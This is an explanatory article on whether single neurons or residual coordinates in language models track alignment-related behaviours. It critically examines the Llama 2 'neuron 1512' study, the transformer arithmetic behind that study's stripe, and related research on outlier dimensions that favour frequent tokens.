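# Single neurons in pretrained language models that correlate with alignment behaviours

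## What is a neuron in a language model, and what would it mean for one to track alignment?

A language model is a program that scores every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next in a piece of text. It uses billions of weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and far fewer activations, which are temporary numbers computed afresh for each text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent. The simplest method is to run the model on thousands of texts, record the same activation each time, and look for what makes it rise and fall.

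Some researchers have used this approach to look for units that follow behaviours of interest to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. They report units whose activation rises when a model refuses a harmful request, flatters the user or makes something up. Such a unit could be used to detect the behaviour, and possibly to control it, but the correlation could also be misleading. In *The Mysterious Case of Neuron 1512*, Smith, Baker and colleagues (2024) found one unit in Meta's Llama 2 that correlated strongly with every behaviour they induced, and traced the pattern to a design that nearly all such models share. The value of a finding like this depends partly on the kind of unit involved, and the literature uses the word "neuron" for two quite different kinds.

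### One token through the model

The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, for example, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 32,000, and looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each. Each vector then passes through 32 blocks in sequence, and each block has an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part combines information from the vectors of the current token and earlier ones. The MLP part (short for "multilayer perceptron", also called the feed-forward layer) processes each token's vector separately.

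Neither part replaces the vector; each computes an update and adds it on:

`x_mid = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)`

`x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)`

Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last block, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last token's vector into 32,000 scores, one per possible next token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out a handy consequence of all this adding. Because the final vector is a sum, the scores are a sum too, and one can ask how much any single component contributed to any single token. (This leaves aside a last rescaling before the unembedding.)

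Before each attention or MLP part receives the vector, Llama 2 applies RMSNorm. This divides the vector by its root mean square to control its overall size, and multiplies each of the 4,096 entries by its own learned gain.

Inside the MLP, with `x` now standing for the rescaled vector, the computation is:

`h = SiLU(W_gate x) * (W_up x)`

`output = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + ... + h_11008 w_11008`

The matrices `W_gate` and `W_up` each turn the 4,096 numbers into 11,008. SiLU, also known as Swish, applies the function z / (1 + e^−z) to each entry, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The asterisk means multiplication entry by entry. Each of the 11,008 results, `h_i`, is the activation of one neuron, and `w_i` is that neuron's output vector, a fixed list of 4,096 numbers that the MLP scales by the activation and adds to the residual stream.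 *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced this gated design, called SwiGLU.

A gated neuron consists of three weight vectors. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes two of them as input vectors, which determine when the neuron is active, and the third as the output vector, which determines what effect it has when active. Multiplying the output vector by the unembedding matrix roughly shows this effect as a list of the tokens whose scores the neuron raises or lowers most.

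A gated neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive. Older accounts of neural networks encourage the idea that a neuron is either off, at zero, or on, at some positive value, because they describe neurons that use ReLU, an earlier activation function that turns every negative number into zero. In a gated neuron, if the gate side comes to 3 and the other side to −2, SiLU turns the 3 into about 2.86, and multiplying that by −2 gives an activation of about −5.7. The MLP then adds the neuron's output vector in the reverse direction, which lowers the scores of tokens that a positive activation would have promoted.

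Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give a real example from OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data are public. The output vector of one neuron in the last layer closely matches the unembedding vector for "again". From the weights, they expected mostly positive activations, but on 67.7% of tokens the gate side was positive and the other side negative, which makes the activation negative and "again" less likely. In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The neuron's clearest pattern appeared on the 17.34% of tokens where both sides were negative. Their product is positive, and the largest activations came where "again" was a correct or plausible next word, such as just after "once".

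Anyone who records only a neuron's highest values can therefore miss much of what it does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

### Two things called neurons

Llama-2-7B has 11,008 of these hidden units in each of its 32 blocks, or 352,256 in all. Many papers also use "neuron" for each of the 4,096 entries of its residual stream.

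All 32 blocks add to a single residual stream, so entry 1,512 after the third block and entry 1,512 after the twentieth are the same running total at two moments. Anything large that an early block writes there will still be present later unless another block cancels it. Each block's MLP has its own neurons, so neuron 1,512 of the third MLP and neuron 1,512 of the twentieth are unrelated neurons with the same index.

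Papers use the word "neuron" inconsistently. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, define a neuron as a single dimension of any component's output, which includes both MLP activations and residual-stream dimensions. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word for values that come directly out of an elementwise nonlinearity and call everything else a "unit" or "dimension". *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the narrower definition and counts neurons as the number of layers times the MLP width. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports "4096 neurons per layer" for the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which must refer to residual-stream dimensions. Smith and colleagues apply the word "metaphorically" to the outputs of the attention layers, which go directly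 into the residual stream.

"Neuron" is safer in its narrow sense, which is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. An entry of the residual stream is called a residual coordinate. "Neuron 1512" is one of these entries, so it is a residual coordinate despite its name.

### Why the axes mean something in one place and not in the other

Picking out one number from a vector makes sense only if the individual numbers are meaningful on their own. A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and rotating the axes changes those numbers without moving the point.

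The model's arithmetic does not fix the axes of the residual stream. Attention and MLP layers take input from the stream through some weight matrices and write back to it through others. If an engineer builds a rotation into every matrix that writes to the stream and the reverse rotation into every matrix that takes input from it, the changes cancel. This works even with RMSNorm, because a rotation preserves a vector's length and the engineer can move the learned gains into the next matrix beforehand. The new model gives the same output as the old one for every text, but its coordinate 1,512 is now a blend of all 4,096 original coordinates.

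Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, rotated Llama 2 models this way to compress them. The rotation spreads out a few large values that make compression harder, without changing what the model computes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied the same kind of rotation to a 200-million-parameter model, using a version of RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates. The model's prediction error, 3.02 on their scale, barely changed.

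The same trick fails inside the MLP, because SiLU acts on each number separately. For example, SiLU turns the gate values 3 and −3 into about 2.86 and −0.14. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives 4.24 and 0, and applying SiLU and then rotating back gives about 2.96 and −2.96, so the second number is now −2.96 instead of −0.14. In general, no adjustment of the neighbouring matrices can correct this. Ashkboos and colleagues also rotated the hidden activations, which required an extra computation after the nonlinearity every time the model runs.

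Researchers say that the hidden layer has a "privileged basis", meaning that the architecture makes individual neurons the natural axes. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that single neurons are more likely than arbitrary coordinates to be meaningful on their own. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give evidence that the difference is large in practice. They looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sets were about 100 times smaller when they used the MLP's hidden activations than when they used its output, which has the same axes as the residual stream.

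The contrast between neurons and residual coordinates has exceptions on both sides. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so a natural axis need not correspond to a single concept. Training also makes some residual coordinates look special, although nothing in the model's arithmetic requires it. Elhage and colleagues found that between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer of the model they studied, which they suspect is a side effect of the training algorithm.

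### Alignment behaviour, and two meanings of "pretrained"

An alignment behaviour is a way of responding that developers try to encourage or suppress when they train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Refusal is the most studied. In one training example from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a user asks for a brutal roast full of swearing, and the answer begins, "I'm sorry, but I cannot comply with that request." Other alignment behaviours include honesty, sycophancy (flattering the user) and toxic language.

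Models acquire these behaviours in stages. Meta first trained Llama 2 to predict the next token on 2 trillion tokens of text. This produced a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Meta then made Llama 2-Chat from it in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers like the one above. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

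Touvron and colleagues call the base model "pretrained" and the chat model "fine-tuned", so in their usage a pretrained model has had no alignment training. Others use "pretrained" for any model that somebody else has already trained and released. Smith and colleagues, for example, write of Meta's "pre-trained Llama-2-chat model", which is a contradiction in the first usage. The distinction matters because a unit that tracks refusal in a chat model might be a product of alignment training, or it might have been there beforehand, doing something related, such as responding to descriptions of crime. We can only tell which by comparing the chat model with the base model, and a paper that calls both models "pretrained" can leave readers unsure which one it examined.

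### Four claims about one neuron

Suppose a researcher runs 400 requests through a chat model, half of them harmful. The model refuses nearly all the harmful ones and answers the rest. She looks at neuron 7,041 in the fourteenth block and finds that its activation averages 2.4 on the requests the model refuses and 0.1 on the others. The neuron's activation therefore correlates with refusal on these requests.

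So far, the researcher has found only a correlation. The numbers would look the same if the neuron responded to violent vocabulary, or to the anxious tone her harmful requests happened to have. She also chose this neuron because it had the best figures out of several hundred thousand, and selecting that way makes any neuron look better than it is.

Prediction is a stronger claim. To test it, she fixes an activation threshold, say 1.0, and applies it to 1,000 new requests from other writers. Some are harmful but politely worded, while others only sound alarming, like a programmer's question about how to kill a process. If the threshold still separates refusals from answers 93% of the time, the result counts against the vocabulary theory, and she can use the neuron to predict refusals. But she has not yet shown that the neuron causes them. A speedometer needle predicts a car's speed very well,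 yet breaking it off does not slow the car. The neuron could likewise predict refusals without causing them.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that the information a unit carries only partly overlaps with the information the model uses. They ranked the 768 coordinates of a multilingual model's word representations (the wider sense of "neuron" again) by how much they reveal about grammatical properties such as number and gender, then altered the top-ranked units to see whether the model's predictions changed. The ranking that best identified the units the model uses was not the best one for predicting the grammatical properties. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues likewise say that changing a unit's value and observing the result can establish causation, whereas watching activations or training a classifier on them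 does not.

To test whether refusal depends on neuron 7,041, the researcher holds its activation at its average value for every input. Holding it at zero is simpler, but Arora and colleagues note that the rest of the network may seldom receive that value. Refusals of harmful requests fall from 98% to 40%. She should also check that the model still writes sensible English, since a model that produces gibberish does not refuse anything either. If refusals had stayed at 98%, the neuron might still contribute to refusal, because other neurons may carry the same signal and compensate for its loss.

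The fourth claim is that activating the neuron is enough to cause a refusal. She forces its activation to 2.4 while a user requests a pancake recipe, and the model apologises and declines.

Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. A neuron with many backups can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. A neuron that helps to produce the word "I" at the start of a reply might be necessary for the usual form of apology, but forcing it on would only produce more sentences beginning with "I". Arora and colleagues therefore score a set of units on both. For sufficiency, they hold everything outside the set at its average and measure how much of the behaviour remains. For necessity, they do the same to the set itself. In their subject–verb experiments, both scores were close to perfect with about 200 neurons, counting a neuron at two different tokens as two.

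## What did the study of "neuron 1512" in Llama 2 find?

Smith and eight colleagues at Brigham Young University studied "neuron 1512" less directly than the researcher in that example, who watched a neuron while the model refused some requests and answered others. They attached a second network to the chat version of Llama-2-7B, trained it to change the tone of the model's answers, and then examined what the second network had learned to add. Nearly everything they report about index 1512 in their July 2024 preprint describes the second network's output, and only one measurement comes from Llama itself.

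### How the injected network works

They call the second network an Injectable Realignment Model, or IRM. It builds on Neural Programming Interfaces, an earlier method that Nancy Fulda, one of the nine researchers, helped develop. That method controls a language model's text by altering its activations while it runs. It uses activations from many blocks and trains networks against each other, whereas the IRM takes its input from a single place and is trained much as in ordinary fine-tuning. The IRM is also meant mainly for learning about the model it is attached to.

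For each token, the IRM receives the output of the attention part of Llama's first block, a vector of 4,096 numbers. From this it computes a separate vector of 4,096 numbers for every block it injects into. With Llama's blocks numbered from 0 to 31, the computation is:

`M = IRM(A_0)`

`A'_j = A_j + m_j`

Here `A_j` is the attention output of block j, `m_j` is row j of the table `M`, and `A'_j` is the altered output that replaces `A_j`. Since attention outputs are added directly to the residual stream, the IRM adds the number at position 1,512 of `m_j` to residual coordinate 1,512 at block j.

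An IRM that injects into all 32 blocks has 2.1 billion weights, about a third as many as Llama. One that injects into only 8 blocks has 906 million. The larger version's first layer has 50 million weights, the next three have 150 million each, and the last has 1.6 billion, though Smith and colleagues call these weights "neurons". The counts match a network that expands 4,096 inputs to 12,288 hidden units, keeps that width for three more layers, and ends with 131,072 outputs (32 times 4,096).

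Llama's own weights stay frozen, so any change in the text must come from the injected values. Smith and colleagues reason that to make Llama sound angry, the IRM has to find and alter the parts of Llama related to anger, so its largest outputs should point to those parts.

Their interpretation of index 1512 depends on that step, which is an assumption. The IRM has more weights than GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In principle, it could compute much of the angry wording itself and write it into the residual stream without using any representation of anger in Llama.

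### Three tones for the same questions

Smith and colleagues built the training data from SQuAD 2.0, a Stanford collection of questions and answers. For each question, they prompted Llama-2-7B-chat to give the answer in an angry, sad or neutral tone, producing three datasets of 60,000 question–answer pairs each. One angry answer, to a question about Roman dates, describes naming years after consuls as "infuriatingly inconvenient". A sad one expresses regret that so few plant species grow in London's "concrete jungles". A neutral one gives the approximate dates of the Medieval Warm Period.

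Using the same questions and the same model to write all three datasets was sensible because it kept their content and style similar, so a difference between the angry IRM and the neutral one probably comes from the tone. Producing the datasets took more computing time than any other part of the project, at about 6,000 hours, whereas each training run took about 24.

The training loss was cross-entropy, the standard measure of prediction error for language models. For a text of T tokens, it is:

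`loss = -(log p_1 + log p_2 + ... + log p_T) / T`

where `p_i` is the probability that Llama, with the IRM attached, gives to the token that actually comes next. A token that gets a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the total before the division by T, and one that gets 0.01 contributes 4.6. Training adjusted the IRM's weights to reduce this loss on 90% of the pairs. The team used another 5% to decide when to stop and kept the last 5% for testing.

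This loss measures only how well the combined model predicts the wording of the dataset. It does not favour small changes over large ones, or changes that affect only the tone over broader ones. The study's code repository, DRAGNLabs' *injectable-alignment-model*, includes a setting for regularisation, which usually penalises large weights, but Smith and colleagues describe training with cross-entropy alone.

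### The tone changed and the text fell apart

Before the injection, Llama answered with little or no emotion. It used more capital letters and angry punctuation with the angry IRM attached, and more phrases like "oh dear" with the sad one. Smith and colleagues give examples of these changes but no scores for tone or fluency, so it is hard to say how reliable the effect was.

The damage to the text is easier to see. When asked how many apples fit in a basket, the sad version answered "3. app", the angry version produced a long string of fragments, and the neutral version answered "8 app fit a basket". Emotion cannot explain the neutral version's garbled answer, because the neutral IRM had no emotion to induce.

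Smith and colleagues blame the loss, which does not account for how far the training text is from Llama's usual behaviour. They also noticed that the model sometimes skipped the obvious next token and produced a later one, as in "Roses are Violets are blue".

The samples in the appendix suggest a more mundane possibility, that the training data was prepared incorrectly. Asked what Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have in common, the neutral version wrote, in part, "have interest space with respective initi such space". This looks like a sensible sentence with about every second token missing, perhaps "have an interest in space, with their respective initiatives, such as SpaceX". A model would write this way if it had been mistakenly trained to predict the token after next. This explanation is a guess from a handful of samples, and some of the angry ones are too garbled to fit any simple pattern.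 If it is right, every IRM learned something unrelated to tone, which could account for some of what the IRMs have in common.

### A stripe in the heat maps

After training, Smith and colleagues drew heat maps of the table `M`. Each row is one of Llama's blocks, each column is one of the 4,096 indices, and the colour shows the value that the IRM adds there. In the main examples, they averaged this value over the prompt tokens and the first ten tokens of the answer.

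The team saw vertical stripes, meaning that if the IRM added a large value at some index in one block, it tended to do the same at that index in the other blocks. They called this "vertical continuity". They had instead expected anger, sadness and neutrality to produce different patterns, and they knew of work on image-recognition networks that had linked particular effects to particular layers. They first took the stripes for a bug, then concluded that they follow from the residual stream that all the blocks share.

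One stripe, at index 1512, stood out. It appeared in nearly every heat map, across 24 training runs, five datasets, two random seeds and seven prompts. Smith and colleagues say their published examples are typical and that they did not pick the clearest ones.

These results are less independent than they may seem. All 24 runs used the same copy of Llama. The seven prompts were given to IRMs that had already been trained, so they do not add more IRMs. Five datasets and two seeds allow only ten combinations, so the 24 runs must include repeats or differ in some other setting. Even so, the seed determines the random choices made in training, so a stripe that reappears at the same index with a new seed is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Something about Llama, or about how the team attached and trained the IRMs, must favour index 1512.

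The averaging may also favour indices where the IRM makes the same change on every token over those where the change depends on the token. Suppose the IRM adds 2 at one index on every token, while at another it adds 6 on half the tokens and subtracts 6 on the other half. If the average keeps the signs, it is 2 at the first index and 0 at the second, so a heat map of averages would show only the first, although the changes at the second are larger.

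The appendix reports values for individual tokens. The neutral IRM usually produced its largest values at the first generated token, the sad one at the 14th and the angry one at the 17th. At these tokens, the large values were scattered across the table with little visible structure. Smith and colleagues suggest that the IRM intervenes most strongly where changing a word will do most to set the tone, and that Llama then continues in that tone because it can attend to what it has already written. If that is right, the scattered values at these tokens affect the tone more than the patterns in the averaged heat maps do.

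The appendix also mentions index 760, which looks more specific to emotion than 1512. The sad IRM had its most negative values there, while the angry IRM had high ones, as one would hope to see in a unit that distinguishes sadness from anger. However, this contrast comes from looking at heat maps with thousands of columns, some of which would differ by chance. Smith and colleagues leave open whether it is meaningful.

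### Why index 1512?

To explain the stripe, Smith and colleagues looked at Llama's unembedding, which produces the token scores. This was their only measurement of index 1512 in Llama itself. For several tokens, the weight on coordinate 1512 was about ten times as large as the weights on most other coordinates. The largest of these weights were for short, common English tokens.

Adding to a coordinate changes a token's score more when the token's weight on that coordinate is large. For example, adding 1 to a coordinate just before the unembedding raises the score by 0.02 if the weight is a typical 0.02, and by 0.2 if the weight is 0.2. (The figures are invented, but the ratio is the one in the study.) An IRM could therefore make common words more or less likely with a small change to coordinate 1,512.

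Common words appear in every kind of English text, so this explanation does not require the coordinate to be related to anger or sadness. A later study of other models, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), similarly links outlier dimensions (residual coordinates with extreme values on most inputs) to the prediction of frequent tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found Llama-2-7B's largest activations at coordinates 1415 and 2533, not at 1512.

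Smith and colleagues say it remains unclear why coordinate 1512 plays such a strong role, but suggest that the unembedding weights may explain it. They compare the coordinate to the "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues reported in 2017, a unit whose activation followed the sentiment of a text. The comparison is loose because another network adds the values that make up the 1512 stripe.

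Smith and colleagues also suspect that Llama's unembedding does too much of the text generation. They compare this to a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses data and another reconstructs it, and the second sometimes learns to produce the data with little help from the first. They suggest replacing the unembedding, a single layer, with something more complex. This seems to be the "potential weak point" in Llama 2 that their abstract mentions. The stripes are weak evidence for this theory, because they show that the IRM adds similar values at every block, and Llama's own 32 blocks could still all be doing quite different things.

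### Large injected values are not a correlation with behaviour

The abstract says that index 1512 is "strongly correlated with all tested alignments". These "alignments" are the tones and styles of the study's training sets, though a reader from AI safety could easily take the word to mean behaviours such as refusal or honesty. None of the datasets was built around refusing a request, deceiving someone or flattering the user. The angry answers come closest, since anger can become toxic language, but a typical example is a rant about the Roman calendar.

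The stripe appeared for all five tested datasets, which also counts against the finding. The datasets were anger, sadness, the neutral answers, text from Wikipedia and text from the Toronto Book Corpus, a collection of books. Because the coordinate stands out for both angry text and Wikipedia text, its prominence does not show which of the two the model is producing.

The size of the stripe might still be partly specific to anger. Smith and colleagues say the stripe tended to be more prominent for anger and less so for sadness and the neutral answers, although it was also strong in the Wikipedia and book versions. They could have checked this by subtracting the neutral IRM's values from those of the angry IRM. Both were trained on the same questions, so this would have removed much of what they share and left mostly the effect of the tone. They report no such subtraction and no figures for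 the size of the stripe. Comparing the heat maps by eye would not settle the question either, because at least one set uses a different colour scale for each dataset.

"Correlated" also has an unusual meaning here. Smith and colleagues found that the IRM adds large values at index 1512, but they did not calculate how closely any of Llama's own activations follows anger or sadness. The heat maps plot only the IRM's output, so they would look the same even if Llama's own value at that index were identical for angry and calm text. Of the four claims one can make about a neuron, from correlation to sufficiency, the study does not establish even the first for index 1512.

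The paper also does not test whether the coordinate matters. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports an ablation, although one is easy to run with a trained IRM. An experimenter could set the 1512 entry of every `m_j` to zero, leave the other 4,095 entries unchanged, and check whether the answers still sound angry. She could also keep only the 1512 entry and set the rest to zero. Repeating both tests with a few other indices would show whether 1512 is unusual. If the answers still sounded angry without the 1512 entry, but not with that entry alone, the stripe would be a large but unimportant part of what the IRM does. If removing the entry made the answers stop sounding angry while the text stayed readable, that would be evidence for the paper's interpretation.

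Without such a test, the size of an injected value doesn't reliably show how important it is. A large value might have little effect after passing through the later weights, and a small one could change which of two words the model picks. Smith and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that further work must determine whether a large output marks an important part of Llama or "simply indicates an arbitrary behavior that the IRM learned".

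They did include one control, a heat map from an untrained IRM, which could show whether the stripe comes from the IRM's initial state. Their discussion does not mention what appears at index 1512 in that heat map.

### The authors' own caution, and the missing replication

Smith and colleagues are more careful in their limitations section than in their abstract. They warn of "misinterpretability", meaning ascribing meaning where there is none, and use their own result as the example. They write that it is "far from proven" that Llama contains an index with special influence over alignment, and that relying on it before other researchers had verified it would be "unreasonable and foolhardy". They also allow that the patterns might be artefacts of the broken text, though they consider this unlikely. This possibility deserves more weight than they give it, because the text was so broken and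 the neutral version was broken too.

Smith and colleagues studied only the chat version of one model, so their results cannot show whether alignment training had anything to do with the stripe. The large unembedding weights might already be in the base model. As future work, they mention a related experiment, attaching an IRM trained on the chat model to the base model.

No one appears to have published an independent replication, and the preprint is still in its first version. Repeating the work would be fairly easy, because the code and datasets are public. Training an IRM takes about a day on A100 GPUs, which are common in AI research, and testing and analysing it takes about ten minutes. Anyone with a copy of Llama-2-7B-chat could also test part of the question without an IRM, by running the model on the angry, sad and neutral answers, recording residual coordinate 1,512 at each block,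 and checking whether it differs between the three kinds of answer.

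## Does the transformer's design explain why one index stands out?

Smith and colleagues attribute the stripe at index 1512 to residual connections, through which every block updates one shared vector by adding to it. They make the argument in words, but a little algebra makes it checkable. The algebra explains quite well why a stripe would run through all 32 blocks, but only partly why it is at index 1512.

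### How a push reaches the output

The vector that Llama passes to its unembedding is a sum. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of how Llama 2 obeys an instruction to withhold a correct answer, splits this sum in the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 parts. These are the token's initial vector, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads (the 32 parallel units in each attention part) and the outputs of 32 MLPs. An attached IRM adds more terms to the sum. If it adds δ to coordinate k in some block, and the outputs of later layers don't change as a result, coordinate k of the final vector rises by exactly δ.

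The last RMSNorm and the unembedding then convert the final vector `x` into scores. For token t:

`score_t = (u_t1 g_1 x_1 + u_t2 g_2 x_2 + ... + u_t4096 g_4096 x_4096) / r`

Here `u_tk` is the unembedding weight between coordinate k and token t, `g_k` is the learned gain, and `r` is the root mean square of `x`. If the push is too small to change `r` noticeably, its effect is:

`change in score_t = δ g_k u_tk / r`

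This formula does not depend on the block number, so a push on coordinate 1,512 has the same direct effect on the scores whether it happens in block 3 or block 30.

In a toy model with four coordinates, gains of 1 and a root mean square of 1, the unembedding weights might be (0.1, −0.2, 1.5, 0.1) for "the" and (0.3, 0.1, −0.9, 0.2) for "furious". Adding 1 to coordinate 3 raises the score of "the" by 1.5 and lowers that of "furious" by 0.9, which moves the gap between them by 2.4. Adding 1 to coordinate 2 moves the gap by only 0.3, and adding 1 to coordinate 1 or 4 moves it even less. The model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, so the shift of 2.4 makes "the" about 11 times as likely relative to "furious", while a shift of 0.3 changes that ratio by a factor of about 1.35.

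The same quantities determine how the IRM learns. The gradient at a position is the rate at which the loss changes as the IRM adds more there. Its direct part is:

`gradient at k = (g_k / r) × (average u_tk over the model's predictions − u_ck)`

where c is the token that actually comes next, and the average counts each token in proportion to its predicted probability. If the toy model gives "the" a probability of 0.8 and "furious" 0.2, and the next word is "furious", the gradients at the four coordinates are −0.16, −0.24, 1.92 and −0.08. Plain gradient descent would change coordinate 3 at least eight times as much as any other. It would do so in every block, because the direct gradient is the same in every block, and a heat map of the result would show a vertical stripe.

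No term in the formula refers to tone, which fits the stripe's appearance for Wikipedia text as well as for anger.

### What the formula leaves out

The main omission is the effect of later layers. A push in block 3 changes the input of the 28 blocks that follow, which may amplify it, cancel it or respond in an unrelated way. Ferrando and colleagues describe evidence that the residual stream's length grows exponentially with depth in several models. A push of fixed size is therefore a larger share of the vector in an early block and should affect the following layers more. Ferrando and colleagues also mention the hypothesis that some components erase information that earlier ones stored.

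The full gradient is the sum of a direct part, which all blocks share, and an indirect part, which differs from block to block. A clean stripe should appear only where the direct part dominates, which would explain why most of the 4,096 columns have no stripe as bold as the one at 1512.

The formula also contains the gain `g_k`, which Smith and colleagues do not report. They found that the weights at coordinate 1512 are about ten times as large as those at most other coordinates, but a gain one tenth of the usual size would cancel that difference. Trained models can have gains this small. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model in which most gains stayed near 1, but the gain at one coordinate with extreme values fell as low as 0.004. Anyone with a copy of Llama 2 could check the gain at 1512 in a few minutes.

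Large weights are also weak evidence of how much Llama itself uses a coordinate. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) points out that in a classifier trained on a model's activations, a unit contributes its weight times its value, so a large weight on a value near zero contributes almost nothing. The paper also found a stripe in two earlier language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had extreme values at the same coordinates in every layer. It traced BERT's extreme values to the vector that marks the first position in a text, from which the residual connections carried them to later layers.

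Assuming that `r` stays fixed is harmless for an ordinary coordinate. In a vector of 4,096 ones, changing a single entry from 1 to 2 raises the root mean square by less than 0.04%. The assumption fails for a coordinate with an enormous value, because that coordinate accounts for much of `r`, so changing it rescales every score.

### Llama's own attention layers write heavily to 1512

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) found that the coordinate also stands out in Llama's own weights. The stripe alone might have reflected only a property of IRMs, since it appeared in the output of a separate network. The 2026 paper used no IRM and no emotional text, and it does not cite the 1512 study.

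Dewage and colleagues examined the four weight matrices in each attention layer. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a token attends to, the value matrix determines what information it collects from them, and the output matrix adds the result to the residual stream. Each row of the output matrix feeds one residual coordinate, and a longer row can add larger amounts to it. They flagged every row whose length exceeded the average by more than four standard deviations. They did the same with the columns of the query, key and value matrices, which take the residual stream as input.

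In Llama-2-7B, row 1,512 of the output matrix passed this threshold in all 32 blocks. The same coordinate stood out in the query matrix in only 3 blocks, the key matrix in 2 and the value matrix in none. Attention therefore seems to write heavily to coordinate 1,512 and read little from it. Dewage and colleagues call it a "dedicated write-heavy channel". Coordinate 2,533, by contrast, stood out in the query matrix in all 32 blocks, the key matrix in 12, the value matrix in 1 and the output matrix in 13.

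Attention writes to coordinate 1,512 but rarely takes it as input, as one would expect if the coordinate mainly influenced the final scores directly. The derivation suggests a possible reason: when Meta trained Llama, every output matrix received the same direct gradient at this coordinate that an IRM would later receive, so both may have learned the same shortcut. Dewage and colleagues analysed only attention, so the MLPs could still use the coordinate as input.

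The model is described as "LLaMA-2-7B", without "chat", which normally means the base model. If so, the coordinate was already unusual before Meta trained the model to refuse requests or be polite, which counts against any theory that alignment training made it unusual.

However, this evidence comes only from weights. A long row shows that attention could add large values, but not how large they are on real text. The researchers did test whether unusual weights matter, but they deleted between about 100,000 and 900,000 values at a time, never just the weights of a single coordinate. They also say their method still needs a comparison with shuffled or untrained weights. Chance could produce an occasional long row, but it is very unlikely to explain why the same row out of 4,096 is long in 32 separate matrices.

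### Outlier dimensions and common words

The unembedding weights at index 1512 are largest for short, common tokens. Other models also have coordinates that favour common tokens. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*) gives direct evidence of what the coordinates do in those models.

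Researchers gave eight models 50,000 passages from Wikipedia, each 100 words long, and recorded the last layer's activations as each model predicted what came next. They ranked all the activations by absolute size and called the top 1% extreme. A coordinate counts as an outlier dimension if its median activation is extreme, so it must take extreme values on at least half of the passages. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions among its several thousand coordinates.

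Macocco and colleagues then set the outlier dimensions to zero and measured how often the model's top prediction was correct. They also did the reverse, setting every other dimension in the last layer to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy without them (%) | Accuracy with only them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
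| llama-8b (Llama 3) | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

Removing the 12 outlier dimensions, out of 4,096, lowered the Llama 3 model's accuracy, while removing 12 randomly chosen coordinates never changed it by more than 0.1%. Without the outlier dimensions, the model's predictions also became more varied, rising from 8,034 distinct tokens to 12,030. With only those 12 dimensions left, it predicted just 150 distinct tokens, mostly "in", "and", commas and brackets. Its accuracy was then 1.2%, compared with less than 0.1% when only 12 random coordinates were kept.

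Macocco and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions favour frequent words by default. In pythia-12b, they compared contexts where the model predicts "the" with contexts where it predicts the rarer word "States". The 36 outlier dimensions acted much like a constant, adding about 5 to the score of "the" in both cases. "States" scored higher in its own contexts because the other 5,084 coordinates added even more to its score.

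This pattern develops during training. At step 500, pythia-12b had only one outlier dimension, but it already predicted words like "the" and "of" too often. Outlier dimensions became numerous around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them began to hurt the model's performance at about the same time. The model apparently first learned to favour common words by other means and later came to rely on a few dimensions to do so.

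Three models do not fit this pattern. In opt-13b and gemma-9b, the outlier dimensions add almost nothing to the scores of the words they seem to favour, and removing them has little effect. In stable-12b, removing them cuts accuracy badly but makes the predictions less varied, whereas in other models they become more varied. Evidently, a model can have outlier dimensions without using them to predict common words.

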